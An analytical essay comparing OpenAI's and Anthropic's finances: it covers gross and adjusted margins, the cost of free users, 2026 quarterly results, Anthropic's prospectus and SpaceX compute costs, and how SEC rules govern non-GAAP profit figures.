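The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's marketing expenses include the computing for free users. If they do, the audited gross margin is too high, because it leaves out part of the cost of running ChatGPT.

OpenAI seems to count the cost of serving free users in cost of revenue. The Information reported that it does so by default, and Microsoft's marketing charge is small compared with the $4 billion cost of serving those users.

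However, OpenAI's audited cost of revenue, $7.5 billion, seems too small to include all of its inference costs. Sacra puts those costs at $8.4 billion for 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues calculate $8.8 billion. Cost of revenue should also include the 20 percent of revenue that OpenAI reportedly owed Microsoft, about $2.6 billion. Adding the $4.5 billion cost of serving paying users brings the total to $7.1 billion, which leaves only about $0.4 billion for serving free users.

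The 2024 figures have the same problem. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, an earlier leak that Zitron published in Where's Your Ed At, lists $3.2 billion of inference on Microsoft's cloud for the last three quarters of that year. The audited cost of revenue for the whole year was $2.65 billion. Unless the leaked figures are wrong or include inference for research, OpenAI booked some of the cost of serving users outside cost of revenue.

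Marketing is the obvious place for OpenAI to have recorded the cost of free use, as Sevilla and colleagues suspected before the audited figures appeared. If marketing spending had grown in line with revenue from $300 million in 2024, it would have been about $1 billion in 2025. The audited figure is $4.7 billion higher than that. But Microsoft's marketing charge was small, so nearly all the free use would have had to run on other companies' chips. That seems unlikely, since Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's computing that year. Some of the cost may be in research instead, since Microsoft's research charge was $2.3 billion more than Sevilla and colleagues' estimate for all of OpenAI's research computing.

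So the published lines don't settle where the cost is, and they make it less likely that all of it is in cost of revenue. The effect on the margin could be large:

| Assumption about 2025 | Direct cost ($ billion) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue already includes free users | 7.5 | 43% |
| Microsoft's marketing charge is all free use | 8.0 | 39% |
| The full $4 billion is on other lines | 11.5 | 12% |

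The margin remains positive in every case, so Lovely's conclusion still holds. At 12 percent, though, OpenAI would need far more revenue to pay for $19 billion of research. Even with five times its actual revenue, its gross profit at that margin would have been less than $8 billion.

### The fall from 40 to 33 percent and Microsoft's share

OpenAI's audited gross margin rose from 28 percent in 2024 to 43 percent in 2025. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites press reports that the company's adjusted gross margin fell from 40 percent to about 33 percent over the same period. The two measures must cover different costs.

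The adjusted margin seems to count inference for all users and little else. In 2024, The Information reported $2.4 billion of inference and hosting on revenue of about $4 billion, which gives 40 percent. In 2025 revenue grew 3.3 times. If the inference bill was $8.8 billion, it grew 3.7 times, so the cost per dollar of revenue rose from 60 to 67 cents:

0.60 × 3.7 ÷ 3.3 = 0.67

Microsoft's share can't be part of that 67 cents. If it were, only $6.2 billion would be left for inference, and press reports put inference above $8 billion. This suggests a way to reconcile the different margins for 2025:

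| Costs included | $ billion | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Paying users, Microsoft's share and small items (audited) | 7.5 | 43% |
| All users, without Microsoft's share (adjusted) | 8.8 | 33% |
| All users and Microsoft's share | 11.4 | 13% |

The last row is close to the 12 percent in the earlier table, but my method there was only partly different, since both figures use the same 2025 estimates of inference.

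 That overlap makes the agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

If this reading is right, the two trends are compatible. The cost of serving paying users fell relative to what they paid, which raised the audited margin and fits the reported rise in compute margin. The adjusted margin fell because it includes the growing cost of free users.

The exact size of Microsoft's share is uncertain. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* cites Zitron's figures for the payments, $493.8 million in 2024 and $865.9 million in the first three quarters of 2025. Zitron estimated OpenAI's revenue by dividing such payments by 20 percent, which gives $2.5 billion for 2024, a third less than the audited $3.7 billion. Pixel Envy points out that he also put revenue for the first half of 2025 at $2.27 billion and doubted that OpenAI could have reached $13 billion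 for the year. The audited statement confirms the $13 billion.

The payments for 2024 were therefore only about 13 percent of revenue. Microsoft also shares some of its own revenue with OpenAI, so the leaked amounts may be OpenAI's payments minus Microsoft's. If the payments were 13 percent of revenue instead of 20, the margin in the last row of the table would be about 20 percent.

Under the revenue share, OpenAI pays the same percentage of each extra dollar however cheaply it serves its customers, so better chips and software can't reduce it. Sacra reports that total payments are now capped and run only through 2030. Once OpenAI reaches the cap, it will keep up to 20 cents more of each dollar, even if its technology doesn't improve.

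### The quarters of 2026

OpenAI's 2026 results come from press reports. The first-quarter figures and the third-quarter revenue come from people familiar with its finances, while the second- and third-quarter losses come from documents that the Wall Street Journal saw. The losses are adjusted figures that exclude stock-based pay. The first-quarter figures are from Zitron's *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026*, and those for the second and third quarters are from Dina's (2026) *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

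| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Adjusted operating loss ($ billion) | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.7 | 6.95 | −122% |
| Second | 6.7 | 10.1 | −150% |
| Third | 10.0 | 10.9 | −109% |

Between the second and third quarters, the loss grew by $0.8 billion but shrank relative to revenue, which rose by $3.3 billion. The extra loss per extra dollar of revenue was:

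$0.8 billion ÷ $3.3 billion = $0.24

OpenAI's adjusted costs rose by $1.24 for each dollar of added revenue. If that continued, the margin would keep improving but never turn positive. At quarterly revenue of $20 billion, the loss would be $13.3 billion, or 67 percent of revenue, and at $50 billion it would be $20.6 billion, or 41 percent. OpenAI can break even only if its costs rise by much less than a dollar for each new dollar of revenue. At the third quarter's costs, it would have needed revenue of $20.9 billion to break even.

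The 24-cent figure also depends on which quarters are compared. From the first quarter to the second, the loss rose by $3.15 for each extra dollar of revenue. From the first to the third, it rose by 92 cents, because the third quarter partly made up for an unusually bad second quarter.

Stock-based pay added $2.6 billion to OpenAI's third-quarter loss, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. With that pay included, the loss matches the $13.5 billion operating loss in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). That loss was 135 percent of revenue, compared with 160 percent for 2025 in the audited statement.

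The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the quarter's revenue growth to demand for newer models and products for businesses. Dina also credits price cuts and AI agents. Revenue from businesses doubled and is now more than half of the total. Among consumers, 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying, only slightly more than in the previous quarter.

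OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales that partners make, whereas Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full. If OpenAI did the same, its revenue and costs would rise by equal amounts, so its loss would stay the same in dollars but be a smaller percentage of revenue.

At the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its internal expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The article attributes the slowdown partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on November 17. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and pointed to its advertising and cybersecurity products. Advertising revenue had reached a rate of $3 billion a year, or 6 percent of the total, according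 to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business news site.

The slowdown may not show in the fourth-quarter results. If revenue holds steady at $50 billion a year, OpenAI will bring in $12.5 billion that quarter, 25 percent more than in the third, because revenue was still rising during the summer. Its revenue for 2026 would then reach about $35 billion, above its original goal of $30 billion.

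OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80 percent more than it forecast at the start of the year. Cash burn, unlike the operating loss, leaves out stock-based pay and includes the full price of equipment when the company pays for it. A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last just under three years at the 2026 rate. OpenAI is still trying to raise more, but it has cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. By November 6 it had raised about $11 billion.

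## Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's accounts are easier to check than OpenAI's, because a company must file a prospectus with the SEC before selling shares to the US public. The first version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), appeared on October 26 with results through June. An amendment on November 2 added the third quarter. Some commentators suspected Anthropic of leaving that quarter out of the first version to hide weak results. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought this unlikely, since the first version appeared only 26 days after the quarter ended, which is very little time to prepare full statements. The first version did say that third-quarter revenue was 86 times that of late 2024. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, used this to correctly calculate the figure, about $16.9 billion, a week before the amendment.

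Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic sold them at $83. They opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026), but fell to just over $97 by the end of the day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). In May, Zitron had asked why Anthropic didn't go public if it was so profitable. The share price mostly reflects what buyers expect Anthropic to earn in later years, so its accounts are better evidence of what it earns now.

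### The first three quarters of 2026

The results below come from the amended prospectus, as reported by Sacra and Rijo. They are unaudited.

| 2026, $ billion | Revenue | Computing cost | Other operating costs | Operating result (GAAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.73 | 3.39 | 3.01 | −1.67 |
| Second quarter | 11.56 | 5.56 | 5.03 | 0.97 |
| Third quarter | 16.96 | 9.86 | 7.66 | −0.57 |
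| Nine months | 33.24 | 18.81 | 15.69 | −1.26 |

Some of these figures are calculated from others. Second-quarter computing cost is revenue divided by a ratio that Anthropic discloses, and first-quarter computing cost is the nine-month total minus the second and third quarters. The first-quarter operating loss is the first half's loss of $693 million plus the second quarter's profit of $974 million, which had offset part of the earlier loss. Other operating costs, such as pay and marketing, are the remainder. The net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but most of it was fair-value charges on convertible notes and similar instruments.

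Revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Each extra dollar of revenue came with 32 cents of extra computing cost in the second quarter and 80 cents in the third, or 53 cents over the two quarters together.

Anthropic received 74 percent of its revenue in the year to September from about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000. These customers spent an average of $2.2 million each, while the other 40 million or so paid an average of about $230. Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that customers from a year earlier were now spending roughly nine times as much. Much of its growth therefore came from existing customers using Claude more. Computing cost per dollar of revenue was two thirds lower than a year earlier, although critics expect this kind of growth to deepen losses.

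### Cash flow

Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, whereas they used $2 billion a year earlier. About $2.7 billion of the $6.6 billion came in the third quarter, when the company reported an operating loss.

Cash flow can be positive during a loss because some expenses, such as stock-based compensation, use no cash. Customers may also pay before Anthropic records the revenue, and Anthropic may pay its suppliers after it records the cost. US accounting rules also count interest income in operating cash flow but not in the operating result. Anthropic held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it probably earned substantial interest.

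Anthropic had cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year but also an operating loss, so Mowshowitz goes too far when he cites the cash flow to conclude that the company "is profitable". Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it still costs existing shareholders something. Mowshowitz's comparison of money raised with money left is more useful. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it has used up only about $10 billion since it was founded. OpenAI expects to burn more than four times that amount in 2026 alone.

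Operating cash flow also excludes equipment purchases, which have been small so far because Anthropic rents nearly all its computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports capital spending of $482 million for the first half, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Anthropic now plans to buy the chips for some data centers itself, and it will pay for them long before their full cost appears in its operating result.

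### The compute efficiency ratio

Anthropic publishes no gross margin that separates serving from training in these figures. It does report what it calls compute efficiency:

compute efficiency = revenue ÷ all computing and infrastructure cost

| Period | Compute efficiency | Computing cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | 0.58 | $1.72 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | just under 0.7 | about $1.47 |
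| First quarter of 2026 | 1.40 | $0.72 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.08 | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 1.72 | $0.58 |

Tully gives the figure for late 2025, and Sacra those for the second and third quarters of 2026. The others follow from the totals.

A ratio above 1 implies that serving alone costs less than revenue, because the total also includes training and other research:

share of revenue left after serving ≥ 1 − (1 ÷ compute efficiency)

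This gives at least 52 percent for the second quarter and at least 42 percent for the third. These minimums hold no matter where Anthropic records the cost of computing for free users, because the total includes it. They are therefore firmer than any estimate based on the published lines of OpenAI's accounts.

The actual share is higher, but how much higher depends on how Anthropic divides its computing. For the third quarter:

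| Share of computing cost spent on serving | Serving cost per dollar of revenue | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.58 | 42% |
| 80% | $0.47 | 53% |
| 60% | $0.35 | 65% |
| 40% | $0.23 | 77% |

Epoch AI estimates that serving accounted for about 40 percent of Anthropic's computing cost in 2025. If that share was the same in the first quarter of 2026, serving took 29 percent of revenue and left 71 percent. SemiAnalysis's estimate of a margin just over 70 percent for about that time is therefore compatible with the prospectus, but it would be too high if serving made up a much larger share of computing cost.

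Even the correct split wouldn't give the gross margin, because there are direct costs other than computing, such as customer support and payment fees. Sales through cloud companies also affect the ratio of revenue to computing spending, because Anthropic records the full price the customer pays as revenue, including whatever the cloud company keeps. If customers pay 100, cloud partners keep 6 as commission, and the company spends 58 on computing, the ratio is 1.72 when the company counts the full price and 1.62 when it counts only what it receives.

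Serving can bring in more than it costs even when the ratio of revenue to computing spending is below 1. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent about $1.47 on computing per dollar of revenue. With 40 percent of that going to serving, serving cost about 59 cents per dollar of revenue, which left about 41 cents for everything else.

The ratio can also rise without any fall in the cost of serving. A company with revenue of 100 that spends 40 on serving and 40 on training has a ratio of 1.25. If it cuts training to 20, the ratio rises to 1.67, but each answer costs as much as before and the next model may be worse.

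To make an operating profit, a company's ratio has to be well above 1, because revenue also has to cover other costs:

break-even ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − other costs as a share of revenue)

Anthropic's other costs were 64 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, so it would have needed a ratio of 2.75. In the second quarter those costs fell to 43 percent of revenue, so Anthropic needed a ratio of 1.77 and reached 2.08. In the third quarter it needed 1.82 but reached only 1.72.

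### Did a SpaceX discount produce the second-quarter profit?

In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic expected a second-quarter operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion. Zitron attributed the profit to a temporary discount from SpaceX and called the profit "a result of accountancy rather than any improvements to its business model". Anthropic had just agreed to rent computing at SpaceX's Colossus data centers. Under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but less in the first two months, May and June 2026, while the capacity was still growing. Both months fall in the second quarter.

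SpaceX didn't disclose the reduced fee, but later filings allow an estimate. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an unnamed "Customer B" provided 19.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter, or about $1.5 billion. Bloomberg reported in October that this customer is Anthropic. Two months at the full rate would have cost $2.5 billion, so Anthropic paid up to $1 billion less. Anthropic's operating profit was $974 million, so it would have roughly broken even if it had paid the full rate for all of May and June.

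That is the most favorable calculation for Zitron. Anthropic announced the deal on May 6, and applying the full rate only from that day would reduce the difference to $0.8 billion and leave a profit of almost $0.2 billion. More importantly, the fee was lower while SpaceX was still connecting the chips. If Anthropic received an average of 60 percent of the capacity and paid 60 percent of the price, it got no discount. Neither company has published how much capacity was available in those weeks, so the discount could be from nothing to about $1 billion.

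Even a discount worth the full $1 billion wouldn't support Zitron's broader claim that Anthropic's economics hadn't changed. Anthropic's operating result improved by $2.64 billion between the first and second quarters, and the discount could account for at most about 40 percent of that. Adding $1 billion to the second quarter's computing cost would lower the compute efficiency ratio from 2.08 to 1.76, still well above the first quarter's 1.40. Each extra dollar of revenue would have added 46 cents of computing cost instead of 32.

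The timing is also a problem for his explanation. The ratio first rose above 1 in the first quarter, before Anthropic had any agreement with SpaceX. Revenue rose $2.7 billion that quarter from the last quarter of 2025, while computing cost rose only about $0.4 billion.

Zitron offered several other explanations for the profit. He suggested it existed only on a non-GAAP basis, which was a reasonable suspicion at the time because the Journal didn't know what accounting methods Anthropic had used. The prospectus shows a GAAP profit larger than the forecast. He also guessed that Anthropic might be recording customers' advance payments as revenue immediately. GAAP doesn't allow that for undelivered services, and at the end of June Anthropic reported $10.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet recorded. His guess that Anthropic had cut back on training to free up chips for customers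 is harder to rule out, because the total for computing doesn't show how much went to training, and Amodei has described how high demand can take chips away from research.

Zitron also doubted the revenue figures. In March, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in a court filing that the company's revenue exceeded $5 billion "to date". Zitron thought this could not be reconciled with reported revenue of $4.5 billion for 2025 and $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026. The prospectus gives $4.585 billion for 2025, and Zitron's own estimate for 2024 was up to $600 million. Together these come to about $5 billion, so Rao was probably counting revenue only through the end of 2025, the last year for which the company had closed its books.

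But he was right to doubt that the profit would last. He expected Anthropic to spend $11.25 billion a quarter on computing from July, and it spent $9.86 billion.

### The third-quarter loss

Anthropic's operating result fell by $1.54 billion between the second and third quarters. Revenue rose by $5.40 billion, but computing cost rose by $4.31 billion and other costs by $2.63 billion. Rijo reports that the company attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

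The $5.0 billion is half of the quarter's computing cost, but Anthropic could have avoided only part of it. It needed chips to earn the extra revenue and would have paid for them under long-term contracts too. The avoidable part is the extra amount it paid for buying capacity at short notice. The prospectus says only that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts.

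The SpaceX agreement gives an idea of the difference. On the terms published in June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips:

$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 chips × 730 hours) = $5.27 per chip-hour

SemiAnalysis assumed a rent of $3 an hour for Nvidia's GB300, which is newer than many of the chips at Colossus. At that rate, the $5.0 billion of short-term computing would have cost about $2.85 billion. Anthropic would then have made an operating profit of about $1.6 billion, and its compute efficiency would have been 2.2 instead of 1.72. These estimates are rough because Anthropic changed the SpaceX agreements several times before October and may also have rented from others. But the conclusion that short-term prices caused the loss doesn't depend on such a large difference, since a price only 12 percent lower would have avoided it.

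Most of the short-term computing probably came from SpaceX. Customer B accounted for 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue of $14.575 billion, or $5.03 billion. Anthropic reports almost exactly that amount for short-term commitments. If the two figures describe the same thing, Anthropic's payments to SpaceX rose by about $3.5 billion from the previous quarter, which is four fifths of the increase in its computing cost. Its spending on all other computing would then have risen by about a fifth, while its revenue rose by nearly half.

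This also affects how to interpret the fall in compute efficiency from 2.08 to 1.72. If Anthropic did receive a $1 billion discount in the second quarter, the ratio without it was 1.76, so efficiency barely fell. If the lower fee simply matched the lower capacity, the 2.08 was genuine, and efficiency fell when Anthropic added a lot of expensive capacity. It isn't possible to tell from the reported totals which explanation is correct.

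Price cuts had a smaller effect. Adding back the roughly $600 million of revenue they cost Anthropic would raise the ratio only to 1.78, though it would turn the operating loss into a tiny profit. This assumes that customers would have used just as much at the old prices, which is doubtful.

The loss was only 3 percent of revenue, so several items were each large enough to account for it. Without the donation charges, for example, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, even with the expensive computing. The donation charges don't affect compute efficiency, so its fall is more informative than the change from profit to loss.

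Anthropic's spending on short-term computing will rise before it falls. Under the amended agreements, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which it expects in December. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing in the third quarter. If its other computing costs stay the same, Anthropic will need about $7.4 billion more revenue per quarter to keep its compute efficiency at 1.72, and its largest quarterly revenue increase so far was $6.8 billion.

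Nolan reports that Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated data centers open. From January 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceX can give 90 days' notice to end one of the agreements, and from March they can do the same for the other. Cape Fear Advisors point out that SpaceX could withdraw the capacity before its replacement is ready. Anthropic would then save money but have fewer chips to serve its customers.

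## How adjusted profit is defined and what it leaves out

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million under GAAP and an operating profit of about $2.5 billion by its own adjusted measure. Both figures are correct, because a company calculates an adjusted, or non-GAAP, result by starting from its GAAP result and adding back costs that it chooses to leave out. Leaving out those costs turns Anthropic's loss for the quarter into a profit, but it only reduces OpenAI's loss.

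### One quarter under several definitions

The table shows the steps from Anthropic's revenue to its net loss. Most of the figures appear in Sacra and in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). The $4.63 billion and $0.79 billion figures were calculated by subtraction.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Subtracted at this step ($ billion) | Result ($ billion) | Share of revenue |
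|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | | 16.96 | 100% |
| Revenue minus all computing | 9.86 | 7.09 | 42% |
| Adjusted operating result | 4.63 for other running costs | 2.46 | 15% |
| GAAP operating result | 1.07 for stock pay, 1.96 for donations | −0.57 | −3% |
| Net result | 21.94 for fair-value charges, 0.79 for interest, tax and other items | −23.29 | −137% |

Anthropic's two exclusions, stock-based compensation and donations, total $3.03 billion, or 18 percent of revenue. Either exclusion alone would have been enough to produce a profit, with a margin of 3 percent if only stock-based compensation is left out and 8 percent if only the donations are.

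The adjusted figures also change how the year looks. Tully gives adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion for the first half, and Nolan gives an adjusted margin of 19 percent for the second quarter. Together these imply an adjusted loss in the first quarter:

| 2026, $ billion | GAAP operating result | Adjusted operating result | Costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | −1.67 | about −0.6 | about 1.1 |
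| Second quarter | 0.97 | about 2.2 | about 1.2 |
| Third quarter | −0.57 | 2.46 | 3.03 |

Under GAAP, Anthropic went from a profit to a loss between the second and third quarters, but its adjusted profit grew by more than $200 million. Profit fell as a share of revenue on both measures.

### What the US rules require

In 2002 Congress told the SEC to regulate adjusted figures, after a stock-market boom in which many internet companies had advertised "pro forma" profits that omitted ordinary costs. The SEC adopted two sets of rules in 2003.

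Regulation G applies whenever a company that reports to the SEC publishes a non-GAAP figure, including in a press release or on a call with investors. It requires the company to give the closest GAAP figure and a reconciliation showing the arithmetic that connects the two. It also forbids misleading adjusted figures. Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K covers documents filed with the SEC, such as a prospectus. In these documents, the company must present the GAAP figure at least as prominently as the adjusted one and explain why it thinks the adjusted figure is useful to investors.

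Neither rule lists the costs that a company may leave out of its adjusted profit. In *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), a set of questions and answers, the SEC's staff say that a performance measure could mislead if it excludes "normal, recurring, cash operating expenses" needed to run the business. They count an expense as recurring even if it occurs only occasionally and at irregular intervals. freewritings.law (2025) notes that the staff clarified and expanded this guidance in December 2022, adding, among other things, that an adjusted figure can be so misleading that even detailed disclosure of every adjustment doesn't cure it.

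Many technology companies exclude stock-based compensation from adjusted profit because it isn't paid in cash. Suppose two companies each have revenue of 100, other costs of 70, and staff whose pay is worth 40. The first pays staff entirely in cash, and the second pays half in shares. Under GAAP, both lose 10. If both exclude stock pay, the first still reports a loss of 10, but the second reports a profit of 10, even though its staff cost its owners just as much.

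A company can't call a charge "non-recurring" in a filing if a similar one occurred in the previous two years or is reasonably likely within the next two, but it may still exclude the charge under another description. SEC staff also object to companies that remove unusual losses but keep unusual gains, or that change what they exclude from one period to the next without explaining it. A company that publishes an adjusted margin has to publish the GAAP margin beside it, so Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15 percent has to appear with its GAAP margin of −3 percent.

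SEC staff enforce these rules largely by reading filings and writing to the companies. Deloitte's *3.4 Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics* reproduces a typical comment telling a company to discuss its net loss before discussing its adjusted earnings. Staff review does not mean that the SEC endorses a filing, and the cover of Anthropic's *S-1/A-1* carries the usual warning that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

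The guidance restricts AI companies most on computing, their biggest cost. Anthropic included its $5.0 billion of short-term computing as an expense when it calculated its adjusted margin for the third quarter. If it had excluded this expense as temporary, the margin would have been 44 percent. But Anthropic paid for the computing to serve customers and develop models, so it is very close to the staff's own example of an expense that a company shouldn't exclude.

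### Stock pay, donations and fair-value charges

Whether it is fair to leave a cost out of adjusted profit depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader asking whether sales cover the cost of running the business has good reason to ignore some costs that matter a lot to a shareholder.

| Cost | Does it recur? | Does it use cash? | Does it dilute the owners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-based compensation | Every quarter | Not when granted | Yes |
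| Donation matching | Probably, at irregular intervals | No | Yes, if paid in shares |
| Legal settlements | Probably | Usually | No |
| Fair-value charges | Until the notes convert | No | The conversion does |

Stock-based compensation is the hardest of the three non-cash costs to justify excluding. Anthropic needs its staff, who would want more cash if they received no shares. Issuing shares also leaves existing owners with a smaller fraction of the company. The exclusion is useful mainly for estimating how soon a company will run out of cash.

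Stock pay is also likely to grow. At the end of September, Anthropic still had $32.3 billion of expense to record for shares promised to employees, according to EconoTimes. Spread evenly over four years, that would be $2 billion a quarter, nearly twice the third-quarter charge. Many private technology companies promise shares that staff receive only if the company goes public, and they record no expense until it does. If some of Anthropic's awards work this way, its listing in November will have triggered a large fourth-quarter charge, which would make the GAAP result much worse but leave the adjusted result unchanged.

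Even the GAAP expense can understate what the shares cost. Accountants generally fix the expense at the value of the shares on the day the company grants them. Sacra reports that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. Shares granted to an employee in February were therefore worth more than twice their recorded cost by the end of May.

Donation matching, in which Anthropic adds to what employees give to charity, is easier to exclude. Anthropic doesn't need to do this to sell Claude, and the charge used no cash, so a reader who wants to know whether customers cover Anthropic's costs can reasonably ignore it. But the matching is still a staff benefit, and Anthropic will probably record such charges again. If it does, they would be a recurring expense under the SEC staff's definition, even if the amounts are irregular. Anthropic can exclude the charge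 mainly because it isn't a cash expense.

Legal settlements are different because the company usually pays them in cash. Yicai's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic's adjusted profit of $4.1 billion for the first nine months of 2026 leaves out settlement costs as well as stock pay and donations. Under GAAP, the company had an operating loss of $1.26 billion for that period. A single settlement may be unusual, but AI developers face many lawsuits over the material they train on. If a company pays such claims every few years, the payments are part of the cost of making models.

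The fair-value charges are by far the largest item and the least informative about the business. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion through notes that convert into 50 million shares, or $20 a share. If the shares rise to $60, the notes are worth $3 billion to their holders, and the company records a $2 billion loss without paying anyone. If it had sold the same 50 million shares for $20 each at the start, the investors would own just as much of the company, but the accounts would show no loss. So the charge depends on the legal form of the investment. It also tends to be largest when investors think the company is doing well.

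These charges have recurred at Anthropic, so the company couldn't describe them as non-recurring in a filing. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, puts them at $34 billion of the $42 billion net loss for 2025, and they came to another $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. They should end soon, because notes like these normally become shares when a company lists, although the fourth quarter may include one last revaluation. Mowshowitz argued in October that the notes had in effect already converted.

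He also attributed the first-half net loss of $80.7 billion to their revaluation. Sacra's totals imply fair-value charges of $72.4 billion for those six months, or about 90 percent of the loss. Subtracting these charges and the operating loss leaves $7.7 billion of other items, which usually include interest and the cost of issuing notes. These other items are more than ten times the first-half operating loss, so leaving out the fair-value charges alone doesn't bring the net result close to zero.

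Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* uses OpenAI's 2025 accounts as a template for Anthropic's because they show a similar gap between operating loss and net loss. For both companies, the GAAP operating result is the best single figure for judging the business because it excludes the revaluation of notes but includes everything the company pays its staff.

### What private companies can leave unexplained

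Regulation G doesn't cover a private company that briefs investors. Securities fraud law still applies, but the company doesn't have to publish a GAAP figure, reconcile its adjusted profit to one, or define adjusted profit the same way each time.

Anthropic was in this position until October 2026. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had told prospective investors its second-quarter adjusted operating income was positive. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* pointed out that Anthropic had published no income-statement figures except run rates, and that the prospectus would be the first public document to define "adjusted".

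Two figures for adjusted profit may differ if the term isn't defined. Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg report that put Anthropic's third-quarter adjusted margin at 11 percent, on revenue of $16.8 billion. That implies an adjusted profit of about $1.85 billion, some $600 million less than the amended prospectus showed days later. The earlier figure may have been preliminary or excluded fewer costs.

Anthropic's forecast of a $559 million operating profit for the second quarter excluded stock-based compensation, according to Analytics Drift's *Today's signal*. If so, Zitron was right to suspect that the forecast was a non-GAAP number, and it should be compared with the adjusted result of about $2.2 billion, which is nearly four times as large.

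Profit "without training", which Altman claimed in August 2025, is also a non-GAAP measure, though executives rarely call it that. A company that reports to the SEC would have trouble presenting such a figure as its profit, because training is a regular cash expense that the company needs to compete. OpenAI's audited accounts don't support Altman's claim for 2025. Adding back all $19.18 billion of research spending, which includes much more than training, still leaves an operating loss of $1.7 billion. To show a profit, OpenAI would have had to exclude something else, such as the stock pay of its other staff.

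### OpenAI's compute margin and adjusted loss

OpenAI's compute margin was 70 percent in October 2025, while its adjusted gross margin for that year was 33 percent. The gap comes mostly from free users. The table uses the estimates and audited figures given earlier, with revenue of about $13.1 billion:

| Measure for 2025 | What it subtracts | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Compute margin, October only | Computing for paying users | 70% |
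| Compute margin, whole year | The same, about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Audited gross margin | $7.5 billion of direct costs | 43% |
| Adjusted gross margin | Computing for all users, about $8.8 billion | 33% |
| Operating margin | All running costs, about $34 billion | −160% |
| Net margin, OpenAI's own share | Also its share of fair-value and other items | −295% |
| Net margin, whole group | The same items in full | −462% |

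About 4 of the 37 percentage points between the 70 percent and 33 percent margins are there because October was better than the year as a whole. The other 33 points are the cost of answering users who don't pay. The compute margin also leaves out Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. If that share was 20 percent, OpenAI kept about 46 cents of each dollar from paying users in 2025, before customer support and payment fees.

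Compute margin is close to what OpenAI needs to know when it sets the price of a subscription or decides whether to accept a large new customer, since neither decision directly changes the cost of serving free users. But it is the wrong measure of whether ChatGPT pays for itself, because OpenAI relies on the free version to find most of its subscribers and now also sells advertising in it.

金融界 reports $2.6 billion of stock pay for OpenAI's third quarter of 2026, which the company's adjusted loss leaves out. This equals 26 percent of OpenAI's revenue, compared with 6 percent at Anthropic. Counting stock pay as a cost, while still leaving out donations, lowers OpenAI's margin from −109 to −135 percent and Anthropic's from 15 to 8 percent. The standard exclusion of stock pay therefore makes OpenAI look considerably better relative to Anthropic.

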